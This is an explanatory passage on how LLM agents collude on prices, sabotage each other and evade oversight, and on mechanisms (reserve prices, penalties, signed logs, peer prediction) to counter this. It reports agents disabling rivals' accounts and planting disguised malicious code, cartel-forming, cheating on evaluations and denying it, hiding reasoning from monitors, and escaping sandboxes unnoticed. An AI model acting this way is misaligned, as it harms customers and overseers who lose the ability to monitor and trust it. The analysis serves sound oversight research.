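Models that form cartels don't necessarily keep to them. The trade magazine Vending Times describes a test in which Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. As in a bidding ring in a first-price auction, each seller could profit by breaking the agreement, here by undercutting a partner that kept its price high. Counting agreements therefore overstates the harm to customers, because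 they gain when a seller breaks one.

### High prices without messages

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between its sellers. They still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion, but identical sellers in fierce competition would also all charge the same price, slightly above 10. Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the prices stayed, which would distinguish collusion from competition.

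Lee (2026) did measure this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Four sellers with a cost of 1 set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. They saw the last 20 rounds of everyone's prices and their own sales, and were prompted to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of rivals' strategies. The competitive price was 1.33, and joint profit was highest at 2.05. If all four charged 2.05, each would earn 0.20 per round, but one seller could raise its profit to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, leaving the others with 0.08 each.

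Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with as little reasoning as each allowed, and ran each of eleven mixes of these models 20 times. The table shows eight of the mixes. A score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel.

| Sellers | Profit score | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
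| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers scored low, but in 14 of 20 runs they were overpricing rather than competing. Their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers stopped buying. Those customers would have been better off with a cartel. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but like the GPT sellers, they were playing badly rather than colluding.

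The successful cases depended largely on the sellers' opening prices and when they stopped adjusting them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They lowered their prices quickly during the first 30 rounds, then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek settled on a price six cents below Gemini's on average and made clearly more profit.

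It is therefore unclear whether these sellers had a cartel. In economic theory, a cartel lasts because its members punish anyone who undercuts. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for such punishment by copying a running market with two sellers, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing the other seller's behaviour in the two versions. If both sellers had charged 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut also charges 1.63 in the next round. A rival that only maximizes its current profit lowers its price by about a third as much.

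Of nine models given just a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the models' high prices came from fixed rules, often tied to the numbers in the prompt. Multiplying the currency by ten shifted the pricing of six of the seven model setups tested this way, though it should have had no effect.

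Tran and Yu also produced two agents that charge the same price but respond differently when a rival cuts its own. Each started as Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and was trained against one of two scripted rivals before playing against a copy of itself. The agent whose rival copied its last price learned to keep prices high. Its copies charged twice their cost and earned about 50% more than under competition, but neither reacted when the other cut its price. The agent whose rival cheated learned to match cuts. Its copies charged the same price and earned the same profit as the first agent's, and in four of nine training runs they matched a 10% cut so closely that the seller who made it lost money.

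A new seller that undercuts by 10% would profit against the first pair and might well stay, but it would lose against the second. If sellers keep their prices high although nobody would punish a cut, a designer should call this misplay, because each seller is passing up profit, even though their mistakes happen to benefit the group.

Fear of punishment may keep prices high even where no seller would carry it out. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues rewound simulations with GPT-4 sellers and inserted a worry about price wars into a seller's notes. The seller then charged more. In Tran and Yu's markets, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

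Lee's models were the cheapest available, and stronger ones may collude more. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly reached the monopoly price within 20 rounds. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people and language models each wrote a complete pricing program before every game. GLM-5 with reasoning switched on had the highest prices of any group, human or model.

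### Agents that write the rules

An agent can also gain by shaping the mechanism itself. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to port the same Python program, each to a different language, and told none of them about the others. The copies worked on a shared machine for up to four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The experiment had no agreed rules for settling the dispute. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

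In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament to compare how well the program performed in each language, and the winner would keep the codebase. An agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win. It described its proposal as self-serving but principled, and one agent warned in its reasoning against being seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up their assignments.

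A tournament is far better than sabotage, and the agents kept to its result voluntarily. But whoever picks the measure can decide the winner before the tournament starts. If the company's staff know TypeScript best, a test of how easily they can maintain the program would have favoured the TypeScript agent instead. Ali's proposer had the same power when it chose which plan went to a vote, and agents that draft contracts or mediators for each other have it too.

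The two losing agents also lacked the authority to settle the matter. Someone had asked each of them for a particular language, and no principal had approved the agreement that left these instructions unfulfilled. A company can avoid this by choosing the measure before it assigns the roles, or by requiring agents to refer such a conflict to a person. Letting each agent nominate a measure and drawing one at random is fair but not very useful, because if each agent nominates a test that it would win, the draw alone decides the winner.

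### Whether the prompts are to blame

Nearly all these agents had instructions to maximize profit or a bank balance, so they may only have done what their prompts asked, and agents with different instructions might behave better. Prompt wording does affect prices. In markets with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, Garra compared two prompts from Fish and colleagues' study. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The average price was 1.73 with the first prompt and 1.40 with the second, compared with a competitive price of 1.47.

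Neither prompt mentions collusion, so a company could raise prices with an instruction that looks harmless. This weakens the objection as a defence of the models, because businesses want profit and most will give their agents similar instructions. A human sales manager given the same instruction is still expected not to fix prices.

Models can also behave differently under the same instructions. Given the same goal in the same arena games, Fable 5 started cartels and GPT-5.5 refused to join them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. These differences must come from training, and a principal can consider them when choosing a model.

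The objection is stronger where models realise they are in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. Such a model might behave better with real customers, or it might mistake them for simulated ones, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

A single owner can avoid much of the problem by giving its agents a shared goal, so that they gain nothing by cheating the auctioneer. A marketplace of agents with different owners has to rely on its rules instead.

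### Formats, messages and penalties

Garra tested three remedies, with seven runs each, on the prompt that had produced the high prices. The score here is based on prices, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Score | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
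| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty grew with the harm. Each seller built up a record X of how much it had overcharged, and the market price determined a probability φ of being caught. The program then reduced the seller's profit from π to

π − φX.

The sellers saw only their final profits and never learned the formula. Their plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, yet they lowered their prices. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5% of their gross profit on average.

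Such a penalty requires the regulator to know the competitive price, and therefore the sellers' costs. It also applies to any high price, so a seller with unusually high costs would pay it without having colluded, and so would Lee's GPT sellers, whose high prices already lost them money.

The third seller brought prices down most, although it did not undercut aggressively. Its prices varied around the old competitive price of 1.47. Any additional competitor would cause part of the fall, so Garra calculated a new competitive price of 1.38 for the three-seller market. The two DeepSeek sellers priced below even that. A marketplace owner could add its own seller agent in this way, but it would then compete with its customers.

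Forbidding collusion in the prompt seems to be less effective than enforcing a rule against it. Lee summarises an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues with pairs of sellers run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 90 runs under each set of rules. An external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, unlike a prompt that only forbade it. Garra's warning, however, lowered prices somewhat, perhaps because it mentioned monitoring or because DeepSeek-V3.1 follows such instructions more closely.

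Mixing models from different vendors does not reliably reduce collusion either. Lee found no significant difference overall between markets with one model and markets with several. The market with one seller from each of the four vendors was much more competitive than average, but the pairing of Gemini and Claude came closest to a perfect cartel.

Limiting messages between agents makes explicit agreements harder. Bidders with private values who form a ring have to work out who values the item most and who pays whom, which is hard if they can't communicate. Removing the channel had much less effect in Anthropic's and Lee's markets, where sellers could watch each other's prices. A shop has to show its prices to customers, but an auctioneer can keep losing bids and winners' names secret, so ring members can't check whether their partners kept their word. This secrecy matters most in first-price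 auctions, because in a second-price auction there is no cheating for the ring to detect.

The auctioneer can also set a *reserve price*, below which it won't sell. With a reserve of 25, the ring of coders pays 25 for the block instead of nothing. Coder A still gets the block, and the remaining gain of 5 credits from colluding may not be worth the trouble. But the block stays unsold whenever every agent values it at less than 25, even if some agent could have used it. A fixed price of 25 is equally immune to agreements among the bidders, but it doesn't ensure that the block goes to the agent that values it most. If coders A and B both accept and a coin toss decides between them, the winner values the block at 35 credits on average instead of 40.

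The company can also fine a ring. Since the ring saves its members 30 credits per auction, the fines must total more than 150 credits to deter it if the company uncovers only one ring in five. A reward for reporting could make discovery more likely. A second-price auction gives Coder B no reason to break the agreement, but a reward larger than the 10 credits it receives for its silence would. The reward must stay below the fines on the other members, or the agents could profit by forming rings to report them.

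## What oversight a mechanism gives and who checks it

Someone has to find a bidding ring before the company can fine it, and the obvious place to look is the auction's log. An auction leaves a few bids and a fixed rule, so an overseer can check the result by reapplying the rule instead of interpreting the long transcript that agents leave when they settle a matter by talking.

### Rerunning the rules

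Suppose the log of a second-price sale contains bids of 40, 30 and 20 credits and a charge of 39. Anyone who reruns the rule on those bids gets a price of 30 and knows that the charge was wrong. The overseer can also change an entry and rerun the rule to see, for instance, whether a contract would have passed without the planner's vote. Rerunning the agents is less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, points out that the same group of language models can start twice from the same state and end up with different outcomes.

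A dishonest auctioneer could add a fake bid of 39 to the log, and rerunning the rule would still confirm the price. The Australian report suggests that each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic key, and that the marketplace keep these records in a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A fake bid would then have no valid signature, unless the auctioneer secretly controlled one of the bidders. A signature doesn't prove that an action happened, but it stops the participant from changing its account later.

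Where honest bidding is a dominant strategy, the overseer can also measure how far a bid is from the bidder's true value, as in the auction experiments. In bargaining, where a false statement can benefit an agent, Albayaydh and Zhao count a violation only if the value an agent discloses differs from the value in its prompt and the difference changes the outcome in the agent's favour.

Both measures require the overseer to know the true value, which is private in live use. The company can plant a test sale in which its own prompt fixes the value, but the bidders may notice. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions.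 A planted auction may be harder to recognise than that test, because token sales are so similar.

Software can also check messages before they arrive. Albayaydh and Zhao put a program between two negotiating agents to test each message against the rules of the negotiation, and outcomes varied less with both models they tested. Requiring a fixed message format raised the share of negotiations that ended in agreement to 100%, from about 97% with one model and 93% with the other. Their first count showed a much larger improvement because the software that read the free-form conversations misread some of them. An overseer therefore has to check both the record of a conversation and whatever produced it.

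Finally, the overseer can act without access to the models' weights. A marketplace can raise a reserve price, withhold a payment or suspend an agent without knowing which model the agent runs on. Suspension has to reach any sub-agents the agent started, or they will keep working. The emergency controls in the Australian report include *circuit breakers*, which slow or halt activity when the agents together use too much of a shared resource. The report recommends hiding the thresholds so that agents can't game them. That makes sense for emergencies, but a marketplace should publish its ordinary payment rules, since agents can't respond to an incentive they don't know about.

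### Choices without reasons

The log entry for a low bid is the same whether the bidder is honest, has made a mistake or is colluding with other bidders. Asking the bidder for an explanation may not reveal which, since bidders in the auction experiments bid better without explaining their bids better. The log also contains only what the mechanism monitors, so careless testing under a contract can look the same as careful testing.

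A bidding ring can leave a normal log, because members who bid nothing look like agents that don't need tokens. A series of sales is more informative. If coder B bids in four of the five sales that coder A misses, but in none of the ten that coder A enters, the company should investigate. Even then, coder B may simply have learned that it never beats coder A.

Other arrangements follow the rules and benefit every agent involved but still harm the company. Suppose the reviewer would spend 3 credits' worth of effort reading a module, and coder A would gain 4 credits from finishing early. They sign a contract in which coder A pays the reviewer 1 credit to approve the module unread. The reviewer is 4 credits better off and coder A 3. If the missed faults cost the company 20 credits, the deal is a net loss, but it counts as efficient if the total includes only the agents' payoffs. The overseer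 sees a valid contract, a completed payment and an approved module. To rule out such deals, the designer must include the losses of the company and its customers in the total, or restrict what the agents may sign.

A company may not want to rule out collusion by its agents if outsiders bear the loss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that collusion, unlike most failures, typically benefits the organisation that deployed the agents, while consumers pay for it. It cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no way to communicate. These algorithms weren't language models, but sellers that use language-model agents have the same incentive. The seller also holds the best logs of its own agent's conduct, which it has the least reason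 to share.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

An overseer who wants to know why a model acts can try reading the reasoning it writes beforehand. Relying on this looked fairly safe in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request, which made it hard for them to hide anything there.

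By December, the UK government's AI Security Institute was much less optimistic. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

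Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better pretraining helps models reason without writing, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

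Even the reasoning a model writes down can mislead a monitor. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of its violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible justification may have led the monitor to accept a violation, and two models from one family may miss the same violations, but OpenAI gives neither an explanation nor the number of cases. In other studies, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

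Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't reliable either. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), when testers asked about the cheating, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated.

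These results make a record of actions more valuable, but monitors can miss bad actions too. AISI told models to break out of simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

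A bid is a single number, so an agent can hide much less in it than in a computer program. A mechanism makes an agent easier to oversee as long as the agent can only bid, vote or sign. If the agent can also run programs on the auctioneer's server, the overseer faces the same problem as AISI's monitor. The sandbox results suggest keeping the bidding interface narrow, so that an agent needs many steps to get around it.

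### Terms and evidence in prose

When a contract is written in prose, the evidence that someone has fulfilled it is often prose too. Even a form with fixed fields can be ambiguous. In an example from the Australian report, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. Although both are honest, the buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. The report recommends that organisations agree beforehand on what such terms mean and whose interpretation will settle a dispute.

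Evidence may also be worthless even when nobody meant to deceive. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts it had made up. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people kept telling them there was no list. A judge that only checked whether the file existed would have made the same mistake. Each item in a shared record therefore needs a note of who created it and from what source.

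When there is too much prose for people to read, the judge is usually another language model. Such a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, follow instructions hidden in the evidence, or miss the same faults as the agent it is grading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

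### Keeping a report out of its own grade

Suppose the company asks several agents which payment provider to use and pays them for good advice. The simplest design gives one model all the reports and has it choose the provider, judge the advice and set the payments. An adviser can then earn more by writing whatever impresses that model. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes separating these tasks. An adviser's report should influence the choice of provider but must not help determine the answer it is scored against.

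The company turns each report into a list of official claims, such as a predicted cost and completion date, without the persuasive wording. It then chooses a provider using every adviser's claims. To set the payments, a separate judge grades each adviser using only evidence the adviser didn't write, such as hidden tests, a later audit or the other advisers' reports. A written explanation of the decision comes last and can't change any payment. Calling the same model a second time to do the grading doesn't separate it from the choice of provider if that call includes the graded adviser's report or a summary based on it.

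Some influence will usually leak through. Della Penna compares the judge in use with an ideal one that the adviser can't influence, and writes ε for the largest difference between them in the probability of any verdict. Let L be the most that a verdict can change the adviser's pay, and m the smallest amount by which an honest report earns more than a dishonest one under the ideal judge. Let D be the most that the adviser can gain elsewhere by steering the decision, for instance because its owner sells one of the products. Honest advice is an equilibrium if

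m > D + 2Lε.

The leak counts twice because it can lower the pay for an honest report by Lε and raise the pay for a dishonest one by the same amount. If a good verdict pays 100 credits, m is 30 and D is 10, then ε must be below 0.1, so the actual judge's chance of giving a good verdict must be within 10 percentage points of the ideal judge's.

An adviser can exploit a faulty judge by influencing the grade it receives or by giving answers that fit a bias the judge already has. Suppose an adviser earns 100 credits for correctly predicting whether a module will pass. If an ideal judge would pass half the modules, either prediction earns 50 credits on average.

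| What is wrong with the judge | Average pay for predicting "pass" | Average pay for predicting "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Passes 60% of modules if the agent predicts "pass" | 60 | 50 |
| Passes 60% of modules whatever the agent predicts | 60 | 40 |

In the last row, the agent cannot influence its grade, but it still gains the most by saying "pass" whatever it believes. Hiding the report from the judge would fix the problem in the second row only. The company also has to test the judge for bias, using modules whose quality it already knows.

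Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's outside interests only if the judge is accurate enough. If the company multiplies all payments by c, the condition becomes c(m − 2Lε) > D. With ε = 0.05 and D = 50, payments must be more than 2.5 times as large. With ε = 0.2, m − 2Lε is −10, so no multiple is enough, and larger payments can increase the profit from manipulation.

The company could instead settle some cases with a better procedure, such as a careful human audit. If it does this with probability p, the leak falls to (1 − p)ε. With ε = 0.2 and D = 10 again, the company has to audit more than half the cases. It must choose the audited cases at random, because an adviser that could predict the audits would lie in the other cases.

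The company can estimate the leak by swapping an adviser's report for another, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing how often the verdict changes. Della Penna proves that every such payment system can build a reference of this kind by running its own judge on a randomly drawn report. The system's leak measured against this reference is at most twice the smallest leak that any reference would give.

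Such tests can reveal a leak but can't rule out a larger one. A guarantee has to come from the design. For example, the judge could add enough randomness that no report changes the probability of any verdict by more than a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105. The leak is then at most 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, just under the limit in the first example. But the randomness also makes the grades less accurate, which lowers m.

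All these results are proofs, and Della Penna proposes experiments on language models but reports none. The theory also doesn't cover advisers who collude, or one owner who runs several advisers, since the evidence for one adviser's grade could then come from the owner's other advisers. If the company always follows the advice, it learns how the chosen provider performs but never how the others would have done. It may therefore have to choose a provider at random occasionally, or grade the advisers on something it can measure whichever provider it picks.

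### Paying agents for matching reports

If the company has no hidden test or audit, it can still use *peer prediction*, which pays agents according to how their reports relate to each other. Suppose half of all modules have a security hole, and two agents check the same module. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and both get 10 credits if their reports match.

An agent that finds a hole expects the other to report one with probability

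0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

It therefore earns 6.8 credits on average by reporting the hole and 3.2 by hiding it. Honest reporting is an equilibrium even though nobody ever learns whether the module was safe.

Della Penna shows why this can work better than paying everyone according to the group's decision. In a large group, one report rarely changes a majority decision, so a lie has almost no effect on the liar's pay. The table gives the difference in average pay between an honest and a dishonest report when each agent is right 70% of the time and the payment is 100 credits.

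| What the payment depends on | 5 agents | 21 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The group's decision and whether it was right | At most 26 | At most 3 |
| Whether the report matches the majority of the others | 23 | 37 |

With five agents, the group payment may give an equally strong incentive. With 21, it hardly rewards honesty at all.

Matching payments also have bad equilibria. If both agents always report "no hole", they always match and get 10 credits each without opening a file, which is more than they would get by reporting honestly. Neither agent can gain by being the only one to change its reports. Another equilibrium is for both agents to choose their reports at random with equal probability, because each then gets 5 credits on average whatever it reports.

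Simple matching can fail even when the other agent is honest. Suppose only a tenth of the modules have a hole. An agent that thinks it has found one is probably mistaken, because there are so many safe modules to misjudge. The other agent will report a hole with probability 0.38, so the first agent earns 3.8 credits on average by reporting the hole and 6.2 by calling the module safe. Della Penna's example avoids this problem by assuming that both answers are equally likely, but that assumption would often be wrong in security reviews, which look for rare faults.

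One remedy is to subtract 10 credits whenever an agent's report also matches what the other agent said about a different, randomly chosen module. When holes are rare, an agent that finds one now gains 1.2 credits on average by reporting it and loses 1.2 by hiding it. The next table returns to the case where half the modules have a hole.

| What both agents do | Matches on the same module | Matches on different modules | Average pay |
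|---|---|---|---|
| Always report "no hole" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Check honestly, with independent errors | 68% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Check honestly, with identical errors | 100% | 50% | 5 |
| Report a hole in the longer half of the files | 100% | 50% | 5 |

The subtraction makes lazy agreement worthless, but the last two rows show a serious problem for language models. Copies of one model that share all their errors earn more than agents with independent errors, even though they are no more accurate. Agents can also skip the check entirely and agree on an easy cue such as file length. Copies may choose the same cue without discussing it, since Anthropic's agents often chose the same name for a branch of their code. The payment also has to cover the work. If checking a module costs an agent 3 credits, a match must pay at least 16.7 credits to make checking worthwhile for honest, independent agents.

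Using models from different vendors helps, but their errors are correlated too, as the voting experiments showed. Della Penna cites experiments by Galanis on how well language models pool what they know when they are paid for it. The models traded on the answer to a question in prediction markets, and they combined their information less well as the problems became more complex. The company can limit the damage by including some modules whose faults it already knows and grading the agents on those directly.

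### Who does the checking

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* organises its guidance by who has authority. The payment-page company governs all its agents, so it can impose any control. On a marketplace, each company controls its own agent, and the marketplace controls the shared rules and infrastructure. On the open web, nobody governs the whole system, so an agent has to treat every stranger as untrusted. The report lists options and leaves the choice to each organisation. For the basics of running a single agent safely, it refers readers to guidance from Singapore's media regulator and from Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners.

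Within one company, the main limit is people's attention. Agents act faster than reviewers can read, and a tired reviewer starts approving everything. The Australian report suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. The company can also plant known errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Mechanisms can save some of this attention because software can rerun every auction and send people only the results that don't match, which leaves reviewers more time for the prose.

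In one of the report's scenarios, sellers on a marketplace monitor their own agents' written reasoning, and a seller that finds signs of price-fixing must inform the marketplace and withdraw its agent. This rule relies on sellers giving up profit voluntarily and on agents writing down their reasoning. A marketplace that uses it needs penalties for hiding evidence and a way to inspect sellers' logs.

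As a fallback, the marketplace can look for prices that move together and suspend the sellers involved. It should first check for an innocent cause, such as a rise in token prices, which would increase every seller's costs on the same day. If it suspects that agents are hiding signals in their messages, it can have another model reword each message before delivery. According to the report, this blocks many such signals but not all.

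The report also mentions looking for collusion inside the models, by identifying patterns of internal activity that accompany coordinated behaviour. These could reveal an agreement that the agents never put into words. Only someone who runs the model can do this, such as its developer or a company that hosts an open-weight model itself. A marketplace that doesn't run the models would have to require the test from those who do and trust their results. Whoever monitors the agents, by this or any other method, should keep the findings out of the agents' training rewards, because a model penalised when caught may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to collude.
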